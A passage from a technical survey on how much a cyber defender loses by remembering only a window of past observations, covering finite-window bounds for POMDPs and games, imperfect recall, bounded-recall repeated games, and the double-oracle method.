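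This guarantee covers only what the attacker knows, not exploits that the model leaves out. It also relies on zero-sum payoffs, under which the defender plans for the most harmful attack. In a general-sum game, the defender counts on the attacker to pursue its own gain, and a poorly informed attacker might mistakenly do something that hurts the defender more.

The guarantee can make the defender too cautious. Suppose a company keeps its database on one of ten servers that look alike from outside, and an attacker has time to break into one of them before the next security check. The company loses 10 if the attacker picks the database server, or 3 if it takes the network offline to avoid the risk. If the company plans for an attacker who knows where the database is, it should disconnect. But an attacker who has to guess succeeds one time in ten, so staying online would lose only 1 on average.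 Disconnecting guarantees that the company never loses more than 3, but against this attacker it accepts a loss of 3 to avoid an expected loss of 1.

Suppose the company adds 90 decoy servers. They cut the expected loss from 1 to 0.1 against the guessing attacker, but they are worthless in the one-sided model because the attacker sees which server is real. The model therefore can't be used to recommend decoys that work by misleading the attacker over time, such as the honeypots in Shinde and Doshi's study of attackers who misjudge the defender. Horák and colleagues' honeypots still have some value because the attacker doesn't see the defender's current action. These honeypots work by being hard to predict, so the defender has to choose their location at random and can't rely on an old location staying secret.

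In Hammar and Stadler's intrusion game, the attacker sees the alerts and can tell when the defender is certain that an intrusion is under way. The attacker then withdraws, so the defender's expected total reward is zero, even though catching an intruder earns a reward. A real intruder who couldn't see the alerts might stay a step too long and be caught.

In other games the assumption makes no difference. In the single-server game with up to four steps, the defender's best strategy and expected loss are the same whether or not the attacker sees the alerts. An attacker who saw every alert would still try to break in at every step, because attempts carry no penalty and waiting gains it nothing. The assumption matters when the attacker can use the alerts, for example to avoid decoys or to time its withdrawal. A modeller who drops the assumption in those games has to deal with nested beliefs again.

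## What does a player lose by remembering only part of the history?

A defender who acts only on its last few observations avoids nested beliefs, but it may forget something it needs. If the attacker's strategy is held fixed, the defender faces a POMDP, and the loss is how much worse the best policy on a shortened history does than the best policy on the full history. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating an opponent as part of the environment is exact while the opponent's strategy is frozen but fails once both players are learning. The POMDP's state must also include anything the attacker remembers, such as a step counter if the attacker lies low for thirty steps after a break-in.

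### Two records that look the same

In the single-server game, suppose the attacker always tries to break in and the defender has waited for three steps. A defender who remembers only the last two observations can't distinguish "alert, quiet, quiet" from "quiet, quiet, quiet", because both look like "quiet, quiet". Given the full record, the probability that the server is compromised is about 0.46 in the first case and 0.23 in the second. A rule that resets the server when this probability is above 0.4 (a threshold chosen for illustration) would reset in the first case and wait in the second.

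The windowed defender has to treat all plays with quiet second and third steps alike, whether or not they began with an alert. Only 14 per cent of them did, so its belief is 0.26 and it waits.

To put a price on this, let the game last ten steps and give the defender a single chance to reset, at step 4. Resetting then pays if the belief is above 0.38, which is close to the illustrative threshold. After "alert, quiet, quiet", waiting loses 5.28 on average over the remaining steps and resetting loses 5.05, so the mistake costs 0.23. This record occurs in fewer than 8 per cent of plays, which makes the average cost much smaller:

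| Observations the defender remembers at step 4 | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| The last one | 0.15 |
| The last two | 0.02 |
| All three | 0 |

With full memory the defender loses 5.87 over the whole game, so a window of two costs it about 0.3 per cent more.

### How old evidence fades

If more quiet steps follow and the defender keeps waiting, the two beliefs move together:

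| Quiet steps after the first observation | Belief if it was an alert | Belief if it was quiet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

The odds of a compromise show why. If the odds are x, the attacker's next attempt raises them to 0.25 + 1.25x, and a quiet step then multiplies the result by 5/9, giving about 0.14 + 0.69x. The added 0.14 is the same for both records, so the difference between their odds shrinks by 31 per cent at every quiet step, and both beliefs approach a compromise probability of 0.31.

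Engineers call the belief update a filter and use the term "filter stability" for this fading. A filter is stable if two players who start with different beliefs, then take the same actions and receive the same observations, end up with nearly the same belief. A reset makes this happen at once, because afterwards both players know the server is clean.

The gap does not shrink at every step, however. If one defender's belief in a compromise is 0.9 and another's is 1, a quiet step lowers the first to 0.86. The second stays at 1 through any number of quiet steps, because this attacker never leaves by itself. Filter stability therefore usually refers to the average gap over the records that the true state would produce, and long quiet runs are rare among those records when the attacker is inside.

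The window a rule needs also depends on the actions available. If the defender can't reset, its belief stays above 0.4 for three quiet steps after a single alert, ten after two alerts in a row and fifteen after three. No fixed window reproduces the 0.4 rule on all these records. If the defender can reset at any time, it needs almost no memory to follow the same rule. From a clean start, any alert raises its belief above 0.4 and quiet steps alone never raise it above 0.31, so it only has to reset after every alert.

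### Bounds on the loss from a window

Yu and Bertsekas showed in 2008 that, under certain conditions, a policy using a finite window of history can come as close to optimal as desired, but their proof doesn't give the window length needed. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, proved a bound on the loss that depends on the window's length. Their method replaces the player's belief at the start of the window with one fixed belief, computes the belief that each possible window leads to, and solves the resulting finite problem. For the server, a window of eleven observations and the ten actions between them gives about 2.1 million cases.

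The bound uses a measure of overlap called the Dobrushin coefficient. Take two states, add up the smaller of their two probabilities for each outcome, and find the pair of states with the smallest sum. Let δ_T be this number for transitions, under the action where it is lowest, and let δ_Q be the number for observations. The average gap between two beliefs then changes at each step by a factor of at most

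α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_Q)

If α is below 1, the best policy that uses only the last N steps loses at most K(αγ)^N compared with the best policy that uses the full history. K depends on the discount factor γ, the size of the costs and how smoothly the model behaves.

For the server, a clean machine stays clean with probability 0.8 and a compromised one stays compromised, so the transitions overlap by 0.2. The alert probabilities overlap by 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. This gives α = 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, which is above 1, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though the table above shows the evidence fading. Kara and Yüksel stress that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their experiments the gap also vanished where the condition failed. If routine reboots removed the attacker with probability 0.3 per step, α would be 0.7 and α¹⁰ would be about 0.03.

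The theorem also requires a discount factor below 1/(4L + 1), where L measures how strongly the next belief depends on the current one. With L = 1 the limit is 0.2, far below the 0.9 or 0.99 common in cyber models. A companion theorem allows larger discount factors, including any below 1 in the reboot example, but its bound depends on the largest gap over all records instead of the average.

*Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) extends these results to the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the states mistaken for each other are. This suits models whose state is the number of compromised servers, because mistaking 12 for 13 matters less than mistaking 12 for 60.

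Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, work with a bound that has no unknown constants. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, every state can follow every other in one step with probability at least p, and every observation has probability at least q in every state. With |S| states and ρ = |S|pq, the loss from a window of m observations is at most

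4(1 − ρ)^(m−1) / (1 − γ)²

The test problem is much like scanning a machine. A hidden condition with two values flips in 5 per cent of steps. The player can either bet on the condition or probe it, which gives the right answer 97.5 per cent of the time but earns nothing. With ρ = 0.0025 and γ = 0.9, the bound drops below 1 only once the window reaches about 2,400 steps, but in the simulations policies improved noticeably as the window grew from one step to five. The best policy for a short window of m steps was to probe once, trust the answer for m steps and probe again, so a player with less memory spent more of its time probing.

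Longer windows also need more data. In this test problem, each extra step multiplies the training data the theorem calls for by more than 14,000.

The assumption about p rules out an intruder who stays until removed, because a compromised server then has no chance of becoming clean while the defender waits. Jordan and Kamgarpour mention a weaker version that lets the change take several steps, but it rules out this intruder for the same reason.

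### Informative observations instead of mixing

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, assume nothing about how the state changes. They require that beliefs which differ by some amount predict observations that differ by at least a fraction c of that amount. This property is called c-observability, and for the single server c is 0.4, the difference between its two alert rates. They compare a player who starts with the correct belief and one who starts with all states equally likely. After t steps, the average difference between their beliefs, summed over all states, is at most

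(1 − c⁴)^t × |S|

This leads to a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for near-optimal policies. The exponent in its running time grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. The policies use a window whose length grows with log(|S|H/ε)/c⁴, where H is the horizon and ε the accepted loss. If a standard conjecture about the hardness of logic puzzles is true, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this class of problems. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses the same kind of window for a player who has to learn the model.

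In Kara and Yüksel's condition, a good detector makes α larger because the proof allows for observations that drive beliefs apart, whereas in the condition of Golowich and colleagues, a good detector corrects a wrong starting belief. The second condition fits persistent intruders better, since it covers the server that never becomes clean by itself. But its bound is still loose, because it takes 116 steps to guarantee an average gap of 0.05 on the server, while the gap in the table fell below that after seven.

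The condition becomes very weak for whole networks. If each of twenty machines has its own detector with the same alert rates as the server, the alerts barely separate the belief that an even number of machines are compromised from the belief that an odd number are, and c is at most 0.4²⁰, or about one in a hundred million. A defender has no reason to care whether the number is even or odd, but the condition covers all pairs of beliefs, including those that don't affect any decision.

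The condition that Golowich and colleagues use also fails outright if there are fewer possible observations than states, as happens when each machine sends one alert bit but can be in four states. They leave open whether a condition on several steps of observations could replace it.

All these theorems are about windows that include the player's own actions, so they do not cover cyber models that stack only observations, even when the attacker is fixed.

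### Approximate information states

A window is one way to summarise the history, and a more general theory covers summaries of any kind. Subramanian, Sinha, Seraj and Mahajan developed it in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems* (2022). A summary is an approximate information state if a model that sees only the summary can do two things for every history and action:

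- predict the expected reward of the next step to within ε, and
- predict the probabilities of the next summary to within δ, in the sense that no event's probability is off by more than δ.

The bound follows from a short argument. Let e be the largest error in the value that the model gives to any history, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest values in the model. One step of planning adds at most ε from the reward, γδD from the wrong probabilities and γe from the errors in later values. So e ≤ ε + γδD + γe, which gives e ≤ (ε + γδD)/(1 − γ). A player who follows the model's best policy loses at most twice this:

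2(ε + γδD) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, D can be as large as 10. If ε and δ are both 0.05, the bound can reach 10, the full range of possible totals, so it guarantees nothing. If both are 0.005, the bound is at most 1.

Jordan and Kamgarpour note that finite windows are a special case of the theory, which also covers hand-made tables and the internal vector of a recurrent neural network. The theory gives such a network a training target, which is to predict rewards and its own next summary. However, training measures only the average prediction error on the histories that came up, while the bound depends on the largest error over all histories.

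*Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) proves a bound on the loss without using probabilities, by planning for the worst case. This approach may suit defenders who can't estimate how likely an attack is. The paper's learning experiment used a toy problem.

### Short memory for both players

Extending these bounds to games raises a new difficulty, since each player must also estimate what the other has seen. Sang and Maheshwari cut both the common and the private information down to the last ℓ items and solve the resulting finite game. An equilibrium of that game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, in which no player can gain more than

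2r(4f + h + 4γg) / (1 − γ)²

even by using its full history. Here r is the largest reward, and f, g and h all shrink as ℓ grows. f is the error in the public belief, h is the error in each player's private belief, and g is the error from predicting new public information with shortened private records. In their worked example, g is zero and f and h equal some number below 1 raised to the power ℓ. If that number is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, a window of ten items keeps the possible gain below r.

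In that example, everyone sees the actions of the player who controls the hidden state. An intruder hides its actions, so the public belief depends on the players' strategies, a case the theorem does not cover.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, study games in which each player's own state changes without influence from the others and only the rewards link them. With rewards between 0 and 1, a horizon of H and a window of m, an exact equilibrium of their shortened game is an equilibrium of the full game up to a possible gain of

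8H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1)

Here ρ is the share of any difference between beliefs that disappears at each step. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.5, a window of 18 steps brings the possible gain below 1. With ρ = 0.1, the window would need to be 109 steps, which is longer than the game.

Jordan and Kamgarpour state that this bound also holds when the players' states affect each other, but the server game is a counterexample. Their assumption concerns the belief that someone could form from both players' records together. The attacker always sees whether it holds the server, so the combined records reveal the state and ρ is 1. The bound then implies that a defender loses nothing by using a two-step window. In the ten-step game, however, a defender with that window lost 0.02 more than one with full memory, because it doesn't have the attacker's record. Intrusions link the two sides' states directly, so the bound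 does not cover them. The paper's learning algorithm also needs a special reward structure, and the paper leaves two-player zero-sum games for future work.

### When short memory fails badly

Without assumptions like these, a player who confuses just two states can lose arbitrarily much, as Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. They also showed that a memoryless policy that randomises can be arbitrarily better than any memoryless policy that doesn't.

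Suppose a company runs a service from one of two sites, and the attacker always strikes the site used last. At each step the defender picks a site, gaining R if it has moved and losing R if it has stayed, and it receives no observations. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always picking the same site gives at best R − 9R = −8R, and tossing a coin gives 0 on average. A defender who remembers its previous choice can switch sites every time and earn 10R, so the advantage of remembering grows without limit as R grows. A longer window of observations would not help, because the defender needs to remember its own last action.

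The same kind of failure exists for every window length. Suppose an alert at step 1 reveals which of two accounts the attacker has stolen. If the attacker waits to use the stolen account until the alert has dropped out of the window, the defender can only guess which one it is. Golowich and colleagues also prove that in general even a near-optimal policy may have no reasonably short description, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

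Even when a good short-memory policy exists, finding it may be infeasible. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a policy that achieves some fixed fraction of the best possible reward, however small the fraction. For policies that use only the latest observation, such an algorithm exists only if P = NP. The same holds if the policy can also use the step number or a fixed amount of memory. For policies that use the full history, the algorithm would require P = PSPACE, which is even less likely.

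These results describe the worst case. Lusena and colleagues say that fast algorithms find good policies for many problems, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. They mention a well-known maze in which the best policy needs only one bit of memory. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems.

### Which intrusions need a long memory?

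Old evidence on the server soon mattered less than the chance of a later break-in, because the attacker kept trying. Now suppose the attacker gets only one attempt, through a phishing email before step 1. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, and a successful attacker stays permanently. Every alert is now evidence about that one attempt, so an old alert counts as much as a new one. After four alerts and then eight quiet steps, the probability of a compromise given the full history is 0.59, but a defender who remembers only the last eight steps estimates it at 0.002.

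A defender facing a persistent foothold therefore needs information from far back in the history, but one or two numbers can summarise it. In the phishing case, the number of alerts and the number of quiet steps determine the belief exactly. Against the attacker who keeps trying, the defender needs only the current odds of a compromise, x, which become 0.14 + 0.69x after a quiet step and 1.25 + 6.25x after an alert. Both summaries work for a game of any length, but deriving them requires knowing how the attacker behaves, since the coefficients depend on how often it tries.

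Rare alerts cause a different problem, because most windows contain no evidence. Suppose a detector notices an intruder in one step out of a hundred. Simon and colleagues tried windows of up to 32 observations for their simulated attacker. A defender's window of that length would include an alert only 28 per cent of the time while the intruder is active, and the window would need 299 observations to reach 95 per cent. A summary that records the last alert and its age solves this and takes very little memory.

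A recurrent network has no fixed cutoff after which it loses observations, so it can learn to remember an old alert. But training usually splits long runs into segments and calculates updates within each one. If the segments are much shorter than the delay between an alert and its consequences, training does little to teach the network to remember the alert. The training runs must also contain enough of these rare events.

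When logs arrive late, a player needs to remember its own past actions. Hammar and Stadler's intrusion model uses steps of 30 seconds, so an entry in a log that arrives once a day can be 2,880 steps old. If the log shows a break-in, the defender has to know whether it has reset the machine since then. A defender whose memory doesn't go back that far may reset the machine again needlessly. Delays also enlarge the hidden state, which has to include the reports that haven't arrived yet. With one-bit alerts, a delay of ten steps multiplies the number of states by 1,024.

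Recording the time of the last reset solves this problem, provided that resets really remove the attacker. A designer who assumes they do may also have the summary discard all earlier alerts at every reset. But an attacker that stole an administrator's password before the reset can log in again afterward, and the summary no longer contains the alert that would have explained how.

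## How can an opponent exploit limited memory?

Most of the bounds on the loss from short memory assume that the attacker's strategy is fixed. An attacker who knows how much the defender remembers can choose a strategy that exploits that limit, and the loss can then be much larger.

### Spacing out an attack

Suppose an attacker needs 20 moves to reach a company's database, and each move triggers an alert with probability 0.5. The defender shuts the attacker out as soon as it sees two alerts within its last five steps. It ignores single alerts because many alerts on real networks are false, although this example initially assumes no false alarms.

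If the attacker moves at every step, the defender has seen two alerts by the fifth move 81 per cent of the time. If the attacker moves only at steps 1, 6, 11 and so on, the defender's five-step window always contains exactly one move, so it never holds two alerts and the defender never reacts.

A defender who counts every alert since the start, and reacts to the second one, does much better:

| | A move at every step | A move every fifth step |
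|---|---|---|
| Steps needed for 20 moves | 20 | 96 |
| Expected alerts in a five-step window | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected alerts over the whole attack | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that the attack succeeds against the five-step window | 0.0004 | 1 |
| Chance that it succeeds against the full count | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

Spacing the moves out doesn't help against the full count, which reaches two after four moves on average.

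The five-step rule still slows the attacker. With a discount factor of 0.99, a prize at step 96 is worth 47 per cent of the same prize at step 20. A window of k steps forces the attacker to leave k steps between moves, so doubling the window roughly doubles the length of the attack.

If false alarms appear with probability 0.02 at each step without a move, the spaced attack produces 11.5 alerts on average over its 96 steps, and a network with no attacker produces 1.9. A defender who counts every alert and reacts at the sixth stops 99 per cent of spaced attacks, typically about halfway through, and reacts needlessly in 1.3 per cent of attack-free periods of the same length. In a five-step window the expected counts are 0.58 and 0.10, so the two cases are much harder to tell apart. The two-alert rule now stops 68 per cent of spaced attacks, because a false alarm sometimes falls near a real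 one, but it also reacts in 13 per cent of attack-free periods. Reacting to every alert would stop nearly all attacks but cause at least one needless reaction in 86 per cent of attack-free periods.

An attacker can still hide from a defender with full memory by spreading out its moves, so that the extra alerts are lost in the random variation of the false alarms. Its 20 moves add about 9.6 alerts, so it would have to spread the moves over about 1,200 steps, or one every 60 steps, to keep the excess within two standard deviations.

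As in the phishing example, keeping two numbers (here the alerts so far and the time elapsed) achieves what no finite window can. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, makes a similar point about games that repeat the same round many times. Some strategies in these games are intuitively simple but need unlimited recall, whereas a finite automaton (a finite-state controller) has some flexibility in what it retains.

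### Forgetting where the decoy is

In the next example, the defender forgets one of its own actions. It has two machines that look alike and secretly puts a decoy on one of them. The attacker enters one machine, and the defender then has time to read only one machine's log. The game is zero-sum, and the defender wins 1 if the attacker entered the machine with the decoy and the defender reads that machine's log, and 0 otherwise. The defender's choice of log depends only on its observation history, which doesn't show where it put the decoy.

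| How the defender chooses | How often it reads the decoy's log | Average winnings against an attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the first machine | Always | 0 |
| Tosses a coin to place the decoy and another to choose a log | Half the time | 1/4 |
| Tosses one coin before play, then uses the same machine for both | Always | 1/2 |

A defender that randomises separately at each step cannot guarantee a win probability above 1/4. Let p be the probability that it places the decoy on the first machine and q the probability that it reads the first log. The defender wins with probability pq if the attacker enters the first machine and (1 − p)(1 − q) if the attacker enters the second. The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4, and the attacker can hold the defender to it by entering the corresponding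 machine.

The defender tosses a coin once before play to choose between two complete policies, "first machine, first log" and "second machine, second log". The policy fixes both choices, so the defender doesn't need to remember its first choice when it makes the second. The attacker knows that the two policies are equally likely but can't infer from this which machine to avoid.

Game theorists call this situation imperfect recall. Kuhn's theorem, under which drawing a whole policy at random is equivalent to randomising at every step, fails here because the conversion depends on the player's record of its own actions. A defender who remembered using the first machine could rule out the second policy and would then be certain to read the first log. Without that memory, both policies remain possible, and the conversion gives each log a probability of ½.

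Drawing one neural network from a pool before each run can therefore produce behaviour that a single network with the same short memory cannot, even if it randomises its actions. The single network can match this behaviour if the defender draws a random number before play and feeds it to the network at every step.

Imperfect recall can also favour randomising at every step, as it did for the company with two sites. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a player must choose left for the first half of the rounds and right for the second half, but its memory is wiped after each round. With four rounds, every deterministic policy repeats one action and fails, so drawing one from a pool also fails. A player who tosses a fair coin each round succeeds with probability 1/16. Pools of policies that randomise at each step cover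 both cases.

### Games without an equilibrium

If the defender in the decoy game can only randomise separately at each step, the game has no Nash equilibrium. For any attacker strategy, there is a machine that the attacker enters at least half the time. The defender can put the decoy there and read that machine's log, which wins at least 1/2, so the defender would have to win at least 1/2 in any equilibrium. But for any step-by-step defender strategy, the attacker has a response that limits the defender's winnings to at most 1/4, so the defender could not win more than 1/4 in any equilibrium.

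*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives the first counterexample of this kind among the works discussed here. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a variant with the same structure as the decoy game. A footballer chooses a direction before the whistle, forgets it, and must choose the same direction again when kicking, while the goalkeeper guesses. They note that an equilibrium exists again if the footballer may pick a whole policy at random in advance, but they exclude this from their analysis because it amounts to a form of memory.

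Deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium is also hard. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding this, even approximately, is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems a program can solve by guessing a solution and checking it with an NP oracle. This remains true if the game is zero-sum and one player has perfect recall, as when a windowed defender faces an attacker who remembers everything.

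Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, define weaker kinds of equilibrium and prove that every finite game has them. They build on an approach that treats a forgetful player as several players, one for each situation it can recognise. In the decoy game, tossing a fair coin at every choice is stable in this weaker sense, because the defender gains nothing by changing only where it puts the decoy or only which log it reads. However, it could double its winnings by changing both together. A learning algorithm that follows the gradient can stall at this point because the gradient there is zero, and a test that changes one decision at a time would also miss the weakness.

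Some games with forgetful players have an ordinary equilibrium. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives a sufficient condition: the game with full memory has an equilibrium in which the player acts the same way at all histories it would confuse with limited memory. That equilibrium remains one when memory is limited, because forgetting only removes possible deviations. The three-step server game meets the condition, since the defender never resets the server, whatever it has seen. In a large game, a modeller usually can't check the condition without solving the version with full memory, which the window was meant to avoid.

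### Repeated games between players with unequal memory

Economists have studied how much more memory a player needs to exploit an opponent. They usually use a repeated game, in which two players play the same round many times and see every past move. In the two-server example, the attacker picks one server to strike each round and the defender picks one to guard. A defender who tosses a coin every round guards the right server half the time.

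A defender that remembers only the attacker's last two choices has 128 deterministic rules to choose from. Suppose it secretly draws one before the first round. An attacker with full memory keeps a list of the rules that fit everything the defender has done. Each round, it predicts which server most of them would guard and attacks the other. A wrong prediction rules out at least half the list. After seven wrong predictions only one rule is left, so the defender guards the right server at most seven times, even in a thousand rounds.

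Neyman and Okada (2005), in *Growth of Strategy Sets, Entropy, and Nonstationary Bounded Recall*, prove the general version. If the player draws from a pool of N strategies, an opponent with full memory can hold its average payoff over T rounds to at most

w + 2M log₂(N) / T

where M is the largest payoff in absolute value and w is the most the player can guarantee in a single round without randomising. As T grows, the advantage of having drawn the strategy in secret vanishes.

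A player can remain unpredictable if its memory grows with the length of the game, even slowly. For the two-server game, Neyman and Okada's results imply that a player whose memory at round t is shorter than about ½ log₂ t rounds does no better than one with no memory, while a player whose memory is longer than about 2 log₂ t rounds secures the full value in the long run. At round one million, these thresholds are about 10 and 40 rounds.

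With the shorter memory, the number of situations the player can distinguish grows too slowly, so the opponent has already learned what the player does in nearly all of them. With the longer memory, the player can choose a random sequence of moves in advance and follow it. It finds its place in the sequence by looking at its last few moves, because a long enough run of random moves rarely occurs twice. The memory window must therefore include the player's own actions as well as its observations.

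When both players have limited memory, an opponent benefits from a longer memory only if it is much longer. Suppose a player remembers n rounds and the opponent remembers Q(n) rounds, with Q(n) at least n. Lehrer's theorem from *Repeated games with stationary bounded recall strategies* (1988), as Ben-Porath restates it, shows that if ln Q(n)/n goes to zero as n grows, the value of the repeated game approaches the value of a single round. An opponent who remembers n² rounds gains nothing in the limit. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, report that an opponent with exponentially longer memory can hold the player to w. Peretz (2012), in *The strategic value of recall*, gives an explicit formula for the limiting value that also accounts for the length of the game.

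Ben-Porath proves similar results for finite automata. The weaker player draws n random moves and repeats them in a cycle, which takes n states. The chance that a given state of the opponent's automaton starts a successful reply to the cycle shrinks exponentially with n, so the opponent needs exponentially many states to have a good chance of success. In the two-server game, an automaton with 128 states can identify any two-state automaton and beat it in the long run, but the same construction needs about 10²⁴ states against a ten-state automaton.

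These theorems rely on the weaker player choosing its strategy at random. If both players must use fixed sequences and the opponent knows the player's sequence, an opponent with equal memory can match every move. *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (Renault, Scarsini and Tomala, 2007) shows that a player with one more step of recall than the opponent can secure nearly the value of a single round in the two-server game when the memories are long. A tiny difference in memory can therefore badly hurt a defender who never randomises.

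Several attackers can also hide their cooperation from a defender with a short memory. Suppose an attack works only if two attackers strike the same unguarded server in the same round. If they choose independently, the defender loses a quarter of the rounds, but if they coordinate, it loses half. Bavly and Peretz explain that the attackers can coordinate without talking by following a long repeating pattern that the defender's memory is too short to recognise. They prove that if the defender remembers m rounds and the attackers remember at most k, the defender's extra loss is at most about 2√(ln 8 × k/m). This bound is loose. Even when the defender has a hundred times the attackers' memory, the bound allows an extra loss of 0.29, which is more than the difference between a quarter and a half.

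These results carry over only partly to a network with a hidden, changing state. The argument about halving the list of rules still works if the attacker sees everything the defender sees and does, as in a one-sided POSG, but its consequence for payoffs does not follow. In a repeated game the attacker loses one round by predicting wrongly, whereas in a network one unexpected reset can undo a whole intrusion. Prediction may also be useless to the attacker, as in the three-step server game, where the defender's best policy is deterministic anyway.

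The favorable result on logarithmic memory carries over even less well, because the sequence of coin tosses that keeps the defender unpredictable ignores the alerts. A defender following it would never detect anything. A real defender needs memory both to hide its plans and to work out what has happened. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall* extends some results on sustainable payoffs to games where players see each other's moves almost perfectly and receive nearly the same signals. Intrusions are very different from these games, since the attacker hides its moves and the defender's alerts are usually private.

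### How much is recall worth?

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. Perfect recall restores only what the player once knew, so the ratio does not include the benefit of seeing the hidden state.

The value of recall, the ratio of the defender's payoff with full memory to its payoff without it, can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the alert in the earlier example names one stolen account out of n. The defender must lock that account at once and replace its credentials a week later, when the alert has left its window, and it earns 1 only if it gets both right. It always earns 1 with full memory and 1/n on average without it, so the value of recall is n. One of Berker and colleagues' examples has this structure.

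For one player, they trace the whole loss to two causes: chance events, like the alert above, and situations that recur without the player noticing, like the identical rounds in the left-and-right example. If neither is present, forgetting costs nothing, because a player who follows a fixed plan can work out what it has done. Otherwise the value of recall is at most

β / α

where β measures how many ways chance can branch during play, and α is the smallest probability with which a forgetful player can follow a given path through the recurring situations. In the account example, β is n and α is 1. In the example with four identical rounds, β is 1 and α is 1/16, so the value of recall is 16, exactly the bound.

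The bound covers every possible set of payoffs on the same game tree, so it can be far from the loss in a particular game. In the ten-step server game, β is at least 1,024 because an alert may or may not appear at every step. The loss from a two-step window in that game was about 0.3 per cent.

The theorem is about one player, but it applies to a defender facing a fixed attacker if we treat the attacker's random choices as chance. Berker and colleagues also connect the idea to security games with several defenders who can't coordinate, since a player who forgets resembles a team whose members don't share information.

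More memory may hurt a player when the opponent can react to it. In one example, a customer gets a free trial of an investment bot before handing over money. A bot that can't tell whether the trial is over acts honestly, because cheating during the trial would end the game. The customer knows this and invests. A bot that remembers the trial would act honestly until it had the money and then steal it, so the customer doesn't invest and both end up worse off.

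Remembering more can't lower what a defender can guarantee in a zero-sum game, because the defender can ignore the extra information. But approximate solutions can get worse with more detail. Berker and colleagues cite work by Waugh and others showing that a finer simplification of a zero-sum game can produce worse equilibrium strategies than a coarser one. Lengthening both players' memory windows in a simulated network therefore may not improve the defence. Berker and colleagues also prove that choosing which few distinctions a player should remember is NP-hard, even with one player and an oracle that supplies optimal strategies.

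### Do real attackers remember more?

A defender might object that real attackers also have limited memory and information, so assuming an opponent who remembers everything is too pessimistic. The works discussed here are theoretical and do not measure what real attackers remember. The objection is more convincing for some of these weaknesses than for others.

To carry out the spaced attack, the attacker only has to know the defender's rule and count to five. It never needs to see an alert. Once it knows the rule, a longer memory may not help. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025) describes conditions under which a player can remember less than its opponent and still play optimally, and cites Press and Dyson's 2012 result that a longer memory than the opponent's gives no strategic advantage. In a repeated game, if the defender's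 rule depends only on the last five steps and the attacker sees those steps, the attacker has a best reply that also depends only on them.

A long memory is more useful for discovering the rule. An attacker may avoid this work by buying the same security product and testing it on its own machines. Working out which policy a defender drew at random is much harder from outside, because the attacker has to see the alerts that the policy responds to. An insider could see them, but most intruders notice only that they have lost access.

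The attacker's limited time probably protects the defender more than the defender's limited memory does. Suppose routine maintenance removes the attacker with probability 0.01 at each step. If we ignore alerts, an attack that takes 20 steps survives 82 per cent of the time, and the spaced attack of 96 steps survives 38 per cent of the time. If the defender looks for two alerts within 50 steps instead of within five, the attacker needs 951 steps to be certain of avoiding the rule. Its chance of surviving that long is less than one in 10,000, so it would do better to move faster and risk the alerts.

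Giving a simulated attacker a short memory window biases the experiment in the defender's favour. An attacker that sees only its last ten observations, with no clock among them, can't count 50 steps between moves. To space out its moves, it can only act at random with a small probability at each step, so some moves land close together and trigger the defender's rule. A defender trained against such attackers may look safe only because none of them could wait long enough.

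## How is an equilibrium over history policies computed and checked?

Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, avoids the cycling that can occur when an attacker and a defender train only against each other's latest policy. It keeps all of each player's trained policies in a pool and computes how often the player should draw each one.

### One round at a time

Each round of double oracle has four steps:

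1. Treat the pools as a small matrix game, in which each player picks one policy from its own pool, and find a Nash equilibrium of that game.
2. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mix, searching all policies and not only those in the pool.
3. If neither best response earns more than the current mix, stop. Otherwise, add the new policies to the pools.
4. Simulate the new policies against every policy in the other pool to get the missing payoffs.

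Suppose three servers, A, B and C, are worth 6, 3 and 1. The attacker strikes one server and the defender guards one. If the attacker strikes an unguarded server, it wins that server's value from the defender; otherwise it wins nothing. The defender's pool starts with "guard A" and the attacker's with "strike A".

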